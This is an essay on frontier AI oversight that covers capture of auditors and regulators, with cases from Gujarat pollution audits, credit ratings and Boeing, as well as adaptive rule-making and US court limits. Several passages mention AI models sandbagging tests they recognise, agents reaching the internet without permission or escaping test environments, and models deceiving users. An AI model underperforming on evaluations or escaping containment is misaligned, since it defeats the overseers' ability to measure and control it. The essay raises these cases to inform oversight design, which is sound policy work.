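Good tests and full access do little good if the evaluator has a reason to soften its report. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually shape their own regulation, because each company has far more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $200 million and save each of 300 million Americans an average of $10. The public would gain $3 billion and the developers would lose $1 billion. Yet each developer could justify spending millions to defeat the rule, while hardly anyone would bother to write a letter supporting it for the sake of $10.

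### How companies capture an overseer

Developers can influence their overseers most directly through money. An auditor that charges a developer $2 million a year and hopes to keep the work for five more years stands to lose $10 million in fees if it displeases the developer.

Job prospects can have a similar effect. A government evaluator who earns $200,000 a year might earn $1 million at a developer, or an extra $4 million over five years. If a harsh report cut the chance of getting that job by ten percentage points, it would cost the evaluator $400,000 in expected earnings. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated had given it more favourable ratings before they left. But Kempf (2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts from Moody's, so the hope of a job can also encourage good work.

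Barring evaluators from joining a company they have recently tested therefore makes more sense than barring them from joining the industry. But with about five frontier developers, the two bans would be almost the same for an experienced evaluator, and either could deter good people from the work. Nguyen and colleagues propose combining conflict-of-interest rules with stable careers and scholarships that recipients repay through public service.

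An overseer can also depend on a company for information. METR, for example, could study four developers' internal models only because the developers agreed. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still lose access to the developer's next model if it publishes a damning report.

Finally, a company can pressure the overseer through politicians. Investors and an OpenAI executive helped launch a political fund in 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. A president who can dismiss the head of an agency can also push that agency to treat a favoured company leniently.

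Each of the seven positions reduces some of these pressures and leaves or increases others.

| Position | What it reduces | What it leaves or increases |
|---|---|---|
| Registering models and agents | Officials make few decisions that companies would want to influence | Officials rely on what developers file |
| Public regulator | Developers do not choose it | Political pressure, and staff who hope for better-paid jobs in the industry |
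| Developers' own safety plans and standards | Little | Developers hold the information and employ many of the people who write standards |
| Supervised industry body | Political pressure, and the pay gap that draws staff away | Industry influence over the board |
| Competing private regulators | Political pressure, and dependence on developers for expertise | Developers choose and pay their regulator |
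| Liability and insurance | Judges and juries rarely want jobs from the company, and insurers lose money if it misleads them | Companies pay expert witnesses and can settle in private |
| Existing law and voluntary commitments | Little | Political pressure on private decisions, and auditors that companies choose |

Hadfield claims that private regulators in a regulatory market would probably be no more open to capture than public ones, and perhaps less so. She accepts that they would want to please their customers, but expects the threat of losing their licences to restrain them. Unlike public agencies, they would not have budgets controlled by politicians. Competitors would also have a reason to tell government if a private regulator exaggerated what its tests could do. The best evidence on whether such incentives work comes from pollution audits in India.

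### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no audit firm could stay with a factory for more than three years in a row. Yet factories could often buy an audit for less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors did not take the measurements.

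Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took 473 factories, left about half to hire auditors as before, and changed the rules for the rest:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old rules reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees.
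- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the repeat readings showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. Under the new rules, these false reports fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in 20.

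Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) The dirtiest factories accounted for nearly all of the drop, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

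The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. Closure warnings and orders to cut off electricity together made up over 70 per cent of the regulator's responses when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than 50 per cent over. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where a factory expected serious punishment.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay made auditors more honest. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. Two years may be too short to know whether the gains would last, since the people repeating the readings could eventually collude with the auditors.

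### Ratings that issuers paid for

Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors. Until the early 1970s, investors paid the agencies to rate the safety of bonds. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued them. In the 2000s, banks packaged home loans into bonds and paid Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. A few banks brought in much of the business, so an agency that was strict about one bond risked losing many other deals.

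According to the federal inquiry into the 2008 crisis, 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Some of this was honest error, because the agencies underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest money also influenced ratings. In one, an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex bonds more accurately than the more commercially minded team that had rated them. In the other, the ratings of an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

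Competition may have made the ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings that were less useful for predicting defaults. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to new bonds of this kind, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

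### Boeing's own inspectors

Aircraft certification shows how an overseer can lose its independence without taking the company's money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

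Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not know about the change. The FAA certified the plane in 2017. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve these employees individually and prohibited Boeing's managers from interfering with their work. Thomas proposes that an industry body license safety officers at AI developers. These officers would face the same conflict because the developers would employ them. They could report directly to the body's board, but that would help only if they felt safe doing so. The board's examiners would also need their own way to find out when a developer changed a model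 after the first tests.

### A regulator run by its members

Members can also weaken an industry body's enforcement from within. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that dealers hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of the 100 Nasdaq stocks they examined. A dealer might buy a share for $20 and sell it for $20.25, but rarely for $20.125. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares therefore lost $250 to the dealers' margin, when the loss could have been $125.

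Newspapers reported the finding in May 1994. Almost immediately, dealers in several of the largest stocks abandoned the practice, and their margins fell by nearly half. The SEC's August 1996 report found that the NASD had known of warning signs by 1990 and had not investigated properly. Dealers had too much influence over its committees and disciplinary process. The NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. It also separated its regulatory arm from the stock market and gave the public more say on its boards. FINRA, the NASD's successor, continues that approach with a majority of public governors.

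The professors could discover the practice because anyone could obtain the price quotations. Outsiders have no similar record of what happens inside an AI laboratory, so an industry body for frontier AI would have to publish enough data for others to check its work.

### An audit law that leaves companies to decide whether it applies

An independent audit achieves little if companies can avoid having one. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes New York City's Local Law 144, which has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 5 July 2023. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish an audit summary and tell applicants about the software.

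In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. A ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. One possible reason is that employers with worse results decided that the law did not cover them.

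Auditors also have a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city lets them decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may also leave out data from particular periods if it discloses the omission.

The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. His auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

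Frontier AI laws leave less doubt about who is covered than laws on hiring software do, because computing power and revenue are easier to measure than software's influence on a hiring decision. Developers would still make some judgments themselves, such as whether they had changed a model enough to need a new assessment. The law could require them to file their reasons whenever they decided that a duty did not apply, so that officials could check the doubtful cases.

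### Whether private regulators are easier to capture

Some of this evidence supports Hadfield. Gujarat introduced private audits because people thought official inspections had failed, and the FAA was a public agency. Banks also influenced public supervisors without hiring them. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks they supervised. Public regulators that put examiners inside AI developers would run the same risk, and might need to rotate them between companies every few years.

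A regulatory market would also have two layers of protection. If a developer had a 30 per cent chance of capturing its private regulator and an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing the officials who check that regulator, it would have a 9 per cent chance of capturing both. The real figure would be higher, because the developer would lobby both and the officials might rely on the private regulator for information.

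But Hadfield's argument depends heavily on the threat of losing a licence, and that threat was weak in the most similar cases. Gujarat's regulator could already strike off dishonest auditors, but lying was common until someone checked their readings by repeating them. The three big credit rating agencies kept their official recognition after the 2008 financial crisis. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large audit firms were left. In 2005 American prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, partly because they feared that another large firm would collapse. A government that relied on a handful of AI verifiers could also find it hard to revoke a licence.

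Hadfield's claim is plausible for private regulators that government assigns and regularly checks, but the evidence is against it for those that developers choose and pay, with few checks. Hadfield says the model's integrity depends entirely on government's ability to regulate the private regulators, and she calls for rules against conflicts of interest. Nobody appears to have directly compared public and private overseers doing the same work on frontier AI.

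### What the American auditor rules require

Current American proposals and laws mostly leave the choice of auditor to the developer.

| | Gujarat's new rules | Illinois's SB 315, as enacted in July 2026 | Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | White House Accord, with its December 2026 timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer, from licensed organizations | Developer |
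| Who pays | Central fund | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Limit on years with one client | Three years, as before | None | None in the bill | None |
| Repeat checks | 20 per cent, unannounced | None | Commerce Department can order an extra assessment | None |
| Who sees the results | Factory and regulator | Public sees a summary and redacted report | Department sees the report; public sees a summary and redacted copy | A committee of the company's board |

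The audits that Illinois requires will not start until 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest and name the people who worked on the audit.

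This prevents the crudest form of buying a good report. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the following year, so the auditor in the earlier example could still lose $10 million in future fees. For security reasons, the developer may also forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. That would make it hard for anyone else to check later whether the auditor had examined the evidence properly.

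The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives officials more control by requiring verifiers to have a licence. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would also cover whether verifiers remained independent of the AI industry and suggest how to protect their independence, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A critical report could have consequences, because developers that broke the verification rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

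Legislators could apply most of the Gujarat reforms without creating a new agency. Developers would pay into a fund, and officials would choose each auditor from an approved list. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, as they certainly would at a frontier laboratory. A single three-year term that the developer could neither end nor renew would give the auditor that time, with no hope of keeping the developer as a customer. A term limit alone would probably do little, since Gujarat already had one when its auditors were routinely lying.

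Officials would also have to keep their plans for repeat checks secret. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of its audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. The lists came from former board employees KPMG had hired and from one person who still worked at the board. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

### How far the evidence carries over

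The lesson from Gujarat is weaker for frontier AI, where some findings are harder to check than a pollution reading. An engineer who repeats a pollution reading can usually tell whether the auditor was roughly right, but two honest teams could disagree about whether a model would deceive its users. If a regulator paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, it might reward them for copying each other's mistakes. Paying auditors for accuracy is safer when they report facts that somebody can verify, such as whether an alarm sounds when an agent leaves its test environment.

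The small number of companies also makes independence harder to protect. The same few developers would provide most of the auditors' work and most of the future jobs for their staff. With only three qualified auditors, random assignment would often give a developer an auditor it already knew well. Duflo and colleagues conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets do not reliably produce accurate reports without regulatory oversight, although a small market might encourage auditors to protect their reputations.

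But with so few audits, officials could check every one. Suppose an auditor reports on 100 safety controls and lies about ten of them. If officials secretly retest a random 20, they have about a 90 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the ten.

When its audits begin in 2028, Illinois could test whether auditors report fewer problems when developers choose them. The state would need the developers' agreement or a change in the law. It would divide each of five developers' audits into ten parts, such as model security or incident reporting. Developers would choose the auditors for a randomly selected half of the 50 parts, and the state would choose them for the rest. A small team would secretly plant one harmless fault in each part, such as a disabled alarm. If auditors chosen by the state reported 80 per cent of the faults and the others reported 40 per cent, that would be strong evidence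 for taking the choice away from developers. A trial this small could not reliably distinguish 80 per cent from 70.

The state could test Hadfield's claim in the same way by giving some of the parts to government examiners. It would need to repeat the trial over several years, because an examiner who reports every fault in the first year might stop after getting to know the company or starting to look for a job there.

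## Whether rules can keep pace with the technology

Even an honest and skilled overseer can be left enforcing rules written for models that nobody uses any more. Adaptive regulation is meant to prevent this by building a revision procedure into the rule. For example, a law could set a pass mark for a hacking test and require an agency to reconsider both every six months in light of recent incidents.

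A vague rule, such as a duty to take "appropriate" precautions, never needs amending, but it is not adaptive in this sense because companies and courts have to work out what it means each time they apply it.

Delaying a rule gives companies more time to comply but doesn't adapt the rule to newer models. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties, and the delay became law in late July 2026, days before most of the duties were due to start. Companies gained 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system.

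### How much can change in 18 months

Most of the draft SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. METR tracks AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months.

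Task length grows about sixfold in 18 months if it doubles every seven months, and about 23-fold if it doubles every four. If the best model could handle a two-hour task when the bill passed, its successors could handle tasks of 12 or 45 hours by the time the rules applied.

These rates are uncertain. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 was even faster, at 89 days, but in March it corrected its method, which cut recent values by up to 20 per cent. METR also says its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The best models have already reached that limit, so the tests cannot show whether the four-month rate still holds.

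A model that can work 23 times longer is not necessarily 23 times more dangerous. Some rules also stay useful much longer than others. A duty to isolate dangerous tests could last for years, but a rule that names a particular test could be useless within months.

### The American record on revising rules

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, set two conditions for what they call planned adaptation. Government must commit in advance to re-examine a policy from scratch, and it must gather new evidence for that review. They examined 32 American initiatives for revising old rules, and only five met both conditions.

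More than half of the initiatives failed an earlier check because the researchers could not confirm that agencies had carried them out or had changed anything substantial. Six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. The federal highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to change those rules.

The most developed programme covers air pollution. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on six pollutants every five years. Outside scientists check a summary of the latest research before officials decide whether to change a limit. Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. As studies showed that small particles do the most harm, the EPA replaced its limit on all particles with one on particles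 under 10 micrometres, and later set one for those under 2.5.

The EPA often missed its five-year deadline for reviews, and it began several of them only after someone sued. Even so, McCray and colleagues think its rules on particle pollution may account for the largest share of the benefits of all American regulation.

Aviation regulators revise their rules in response to accidents rather than on a fixed schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and near misses, then sends recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration and other authorities, which have adopted more than 80 per cent of them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics said officials had resisted the board's advice.

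The aviation model suits frontier AI better, because a five-year cycle would allow 15 doublings at the four-month rate. In all five programmes, one group assessed the evidence and another changed the rules, and the pressure to adapt came from outside the agency. An AI law should therefore create an independent investigator and give the regulator a deadline for answering its recommendations.

### Thresholds that an agency can change

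The computing thresholds in most frontier AI laws cover more models as computing gets cheaper. GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably the first model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 by mid-2025.

A threshold can also miss smaller models that have caught up with larger ones, as Guha and colleagues warn. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth of that in two years, well below the threshold in the American bills. Developers can also let a finished model work longer on each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that computing.

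Bills in the U.S. Congress differ on who would update these thresholds. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have had the Commerce Department recommend changes based on what models can do. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's September 2025 bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, Biometric Update reports.

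| Law or bill | Who can change the computing threshold |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state department starting in 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who reviews it at least every two years but can only raise it |
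| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | The Secretary of Energy, with Congress's approval |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Congress, after recommendations at least every two years |

The FRONTIER Act text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms. Those improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill does not allow the Under Secretary to lower it. The Under Secretary could exempt large models that proved harmless but could not cover a smaller one that had become dangerous. The EU's arrangement is better because the Commission can move the threshold in either direction and elected politicians can still block the change.

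Thresholds can also have gaps from the start. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act covered only developers with high revenue. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore have trained frontier models without any obligations under the draft. The July bill required every developer above 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents. The sponsors fixed this in seven weeks because the text was only a draft. Once a bill is law, closing such a gap takes another Act of Congress unless an agency has the power to close it.

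### Rules written by an agency

Congress can set a general duty and let an agency write and update the details. The agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. The July FRONTIER Act would require this procedure. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would then have to review them at least once a year.

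That first deadline looks optimistic. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office studied 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the department would first have to choose an Under Secretary and set up a new office, although the work could have gone to CAISI instead.

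Agencies sometimes move faster by issuing an interim rule, as the Commerce Department did in November for remote access to advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The ordinary procedure has an exception for urgent cases, but courts interpret it narrowly.

Agencies also tend to weigh a rule's costs and benefits only once. Wansley (2015) argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* that a single analysis can at best fit a rule to the facts on the day the agency issues it. Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would repeat the cost-benefit comparison for the largest developers at least every six months. Each verifier would have to explain in its licence application how its tests would keep up with the technology. The verifier might then replace an outdated test without waiting for a new federal rule, which is much of what Hadfield and Clark hope to gain from private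 regulators.

### Expiry dates

An expiration date forces legislators to revisit a law. Under the June draft, developers' transparency and audit duties would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's limits on state AI laws would have expired at the same time.

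An expiry date is a poor choice for a basic safety duty, because Congress can fail to renew a protection that most members support. In July 2023 it let a programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse, and the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to inspect them. Expiry dates are more useful for powers that a government might abuse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends one for its compulsory reporting system, so that a hostile administration would not inherit a permanent system.

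### Duties that begin when a model reaches a set ability

Legislators can also decide in advance what must happen when models improve, so that they don't have to amend the law at that point. For example, a law could require a developer to monitor a model around the clock once the model can complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours.

But METR's current tests could not reliably show that a model had exceeded the 40-hour limit. The developer would also have a reason to avoid testing, and some models can deliberately do badly on a test they recognize. The duty should therefore apply unless someone can show that the model is below the limit. This would extend the duty to some harmless models, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

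Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's planned revision of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Officials could learn from these disclosures and audits that AI progress was about to speed up.

### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product on a limited number of real customers under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016. The EU AI Act requires every member state to provide access to one for AI. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids fines under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to others.

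Some proposals for drug regulation work similarly. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes a system in which the regulator approves a drug earlier but only for selected patients, tracks what happens to them, and then changes the licence.

The evidence from finance mostly concerns investment. Cornelli and colleagues (2020), in a study for the Bank for International Settlements, found that companies that entered the British sandbox then raised about 15 per cent more capital than those that had not, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by half. These results don't show whether customers were safer or whether the regulator wrote better rules.

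Letting a few vetted customers use a frontier model before its general release would work like a regulatory sandbox. Officials would learn how the model behaved in real use, but outsiders would still be at risk if the model attacked other computers.

### Emergency orders

Emergency orders can take effect within hours, and officials can also reverse themselves quickly. The government lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models after 18 days, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

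The July FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order restrictions on a particular use of a model or group of users while leaving the model available for other uses and users. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making a close copy. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power.

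Each order would bind only one developer and those connected with it. If an order showed that agents could escape through widely used software, every other developer might have the same weakness. Congress could require the agency to decide within 60 days of each order whether to make a general rule.

### A proposal modelled on bank supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks hold more capital against risky loans and let national authorities demand extra during credit booms. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes applying the same idea to models that developers use internally, with safety requirements that tighten automatically as measured risk rises.

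The main measure multiplies a model's training compute by scores from 0 to 1 for autonomy and reach. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations that scored 0.5 for autonomy and 0.2 for reach would rate 10²⁵. If the developer connected it to many more internal systems and its reach score rose to 0.6, the rating would triple. The developer might then have to isolate the model more strictly or commission another audit, even though the rules had not changed.

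The proposal also counts hours of testing, giving more weight to testers who are independent and have good access. With the paper's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers would count as 1,000 if they could examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they could only send it questions. The last measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Weak results on either measure would bring tighter controls.

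Officials would also monitor the whole industry. If the leading laboratories' combined risk rose quickly, officials would have to decide publicly whether to tighten requirements for everyone. They could relax the requirements when progress slowed. A central body might notice several laboratories reaching the same dangerous capability in one month, a pattern no single laboratory could see.

The risk formula scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous model of the time, which is a weakness. If every model became twice as autonomous in a year, the leader would still score 1 for autonomy, and the formula would miss the added danger unless training compute also rose. The proposal's separate capability tests might catch the increase, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be safer.

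Banking also suggests the system could be too slow. Regulators normally give banks up to 12 months' notice before raising the extra capital requirement, although they can cut it at once, as the Bank of England did in March 2020. An AI regulator could take its time loosening requirements but would need to tighten them quickly. The formulas take even longer to change. Regulators agreed the final part of the post-crisis rules in 2017, and Britain will not apply most of it until January 2027.

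The paper acknowledges that AI capabilities change much faster than credit conditions, and that no equivalent of a central bank could rescue the public after a model escaped. It also says that precise-looking scores could give false assurance, and proposes testing the scores in trials before anyone relies on them.

### What frequent revision costs

Some officials have good reasons to dislike frequent revision of rules. McCray and colleagues ask whether it is fair to make a company comply with a rule that government may soon soften or remove. Some officials told them they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. A developer may also plan a training run many months ahead, and a new rule halfway through could waste much of the money spent on the run.

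Large companies can absorb the cost of frequent rule changes more easily than small ones. If each revision cost a company $2 million and the agency revised its rules every quarter, the company would pay $8 million a year. That is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 16 per cent for one earning $50 million. The largest companies can also send lawyers to every review, while a small consumer group may manage only one.

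Revising rules can also weaken protection. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers of federal rules, renewable up to a total of ten years. McCray and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups may avoid reopening old rules because they expect industry to outmatch them.

These arguments are stronger against constantly changing the level of acceptable risk than against updating the tests. Congress could fix the minimum level of safety in the statute and let officials replace outdated tests on set dates, so developers would know the goal and the timetable. It could also require stronger evidence for loosening a rule than for tightening it.

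Legislators could also slow the technology down. Crowell & Moring describes a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency existed. A pause would give officials time to write the first rules, but the new agency would still need a way to revise them once development resumed.

### Measuring which tools work

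For each new danger, a regulator could publish when someone first demonstrated it, when a rule first covered it and when developers complied. For example, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026. If the EU required better isolation of tests by May 2027 and California did so a year later, the EU's procedure would have been faster in that case. Judging the procedures generally would take several comparisons, because one result could depend on who was in office.

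Regulators could check a computing threshold every quarter by testing samples of models just below and just above it. The threshold would be too high if several models below it had the abilities the law was meant to control, and probably too low if none of the models above it had them.

Sandboxes could admit companies by lottery when too many apply. Researchers could then compare customer complaints and injuries at the admitted companies with those at the rejected ones. There are too few frontier developers for this, but it would work for products such as lending software.

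*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests rehearsing emergencies such as an employee stealing an internal agent. Officials could measure how long they take to understand the alarm and get the developer to respond, then repeat the exercise with different powers. If they needed two weeks to reach a decision, the power to stop a model within hours would not be enough.

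## What United States courts and federalism would allow

A power to stop a model within hours is useful only if courts uphold it when the developer sues. American judges can strike down an agency's structure, reject its reading of the law or cancel a fine because officials followed the wrong procedure. Several rulings since 2024 have made these outcomes more likely, and the rulings affect some of the seven positions much more than others.

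### Who can dismiss the regulator

Congress used to protect the members of some federal commissions from dismissal, so that a president who disliked their decisions couldn't replace them. The Federal Trade Commission's statute, for example, allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump fired two of its Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, because he considered their service inconsistent with his priorities. The Supreme Court ended the protection for that commission in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

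The justices held, six to three, that this restriction was unconstitutional. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him. The FTC exercises this power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges their violations, and sues them.

An agency that could block a frontier model would exercise the same kind of power. If its head refused to approve a model from a company close to the president, the president could fire them immediately, even if the statute said the agency was independent. The new authority Jayapal proposes would still have its own income and no duty to promote business, but it could not resist a determined president for long.

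The Supreme Court also noted that it has usually struck out only the invalid removal clause and left the rest of a statute in force. Congress could therefore design an independent agency and end up with a powerful one that the president controls. Congress can limit the damage by putting the criteria for blocking a model in the statute and requiring officials to publish their reasons. A developer could then challenge an unjustified block, but a member of the public would find it much harder to challenge an unjustified approval, because federal courts hear cases only from people who can show a concrete injury.

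The ruling left two possible exceptions. The first is the Federal Reserve, because the early national banks it resembles were never fully under presidential control. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to rely on. In a separate, narrow decision the same day, the Court faulted the administration for not letting a Federal Reserve official argue her case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

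The second possible exception, for bodies with no executive power, is more useful. The justices said that such a body need not answer to the president in this way, and they distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform. An AI accident investigator that only reported its findings to Congress might therefore keep its protection. This is uncertain because Trump dismissed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board in 2025 and the Court did not say which investigators would qualify.

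### Who decides what a statute means

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. The case arose when herring fishers objected to paying for the federal observers on their boats. The statute allowed the government to require observers but did not clearly say that these fishers had to pay.

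Suppose a law requires a new review after "substantial modifications", as the American AI Security Act would. A developer gives an approved model access to the internet, and the agency says this is a substantial modification. Under *Chevron*, the agency would have won if its reading of the law was reasonable. Now it could lose if a judge prefers the developer's reading.

Congress can avoid much of this problem by writing the agency's discretion into the statute, for instance by telling the agency to define a term. The *Loper Bright* majority accepted that a statute may do this. If the law said "substantial modifications, as the agency defines them", a judge would check that the definition was reasonable and within the limits Congress had set. The ruling also left in place judges' deference to an agency's findings of fact, such as a finding that a model broke into a replica of a hospital's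 network.

An AI statute should therefore spell out the regulator's powers, even if it leaves technical details to officials. Bullock criticises the Great American AI Act draft for leaving unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. The Commerce Department might have filled the gap with a rule, but he thinks courts would be sceptical of such a broad reading of its powers. The July FRONTIER Act is safer on this point because it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action becomes compulsory.

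*Loper Bright* also weakens the case for relying on existing law, because officials who stretch an old statute to cover AI can no longer count on judges to defer to them. Export controls are partly an exception, because their main statute exempts officials' decisions from the usual law on court review. A developer could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers.

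### Whether a private board would be more independent

Thomas argues that, after *Slaughter*, a private industry body is the best way to protect AI oversight from sudden political change. He is right that the president could not dismiss its governors. But courts limit what Congress may let a private body decide, under the private nondelegation doctrine.

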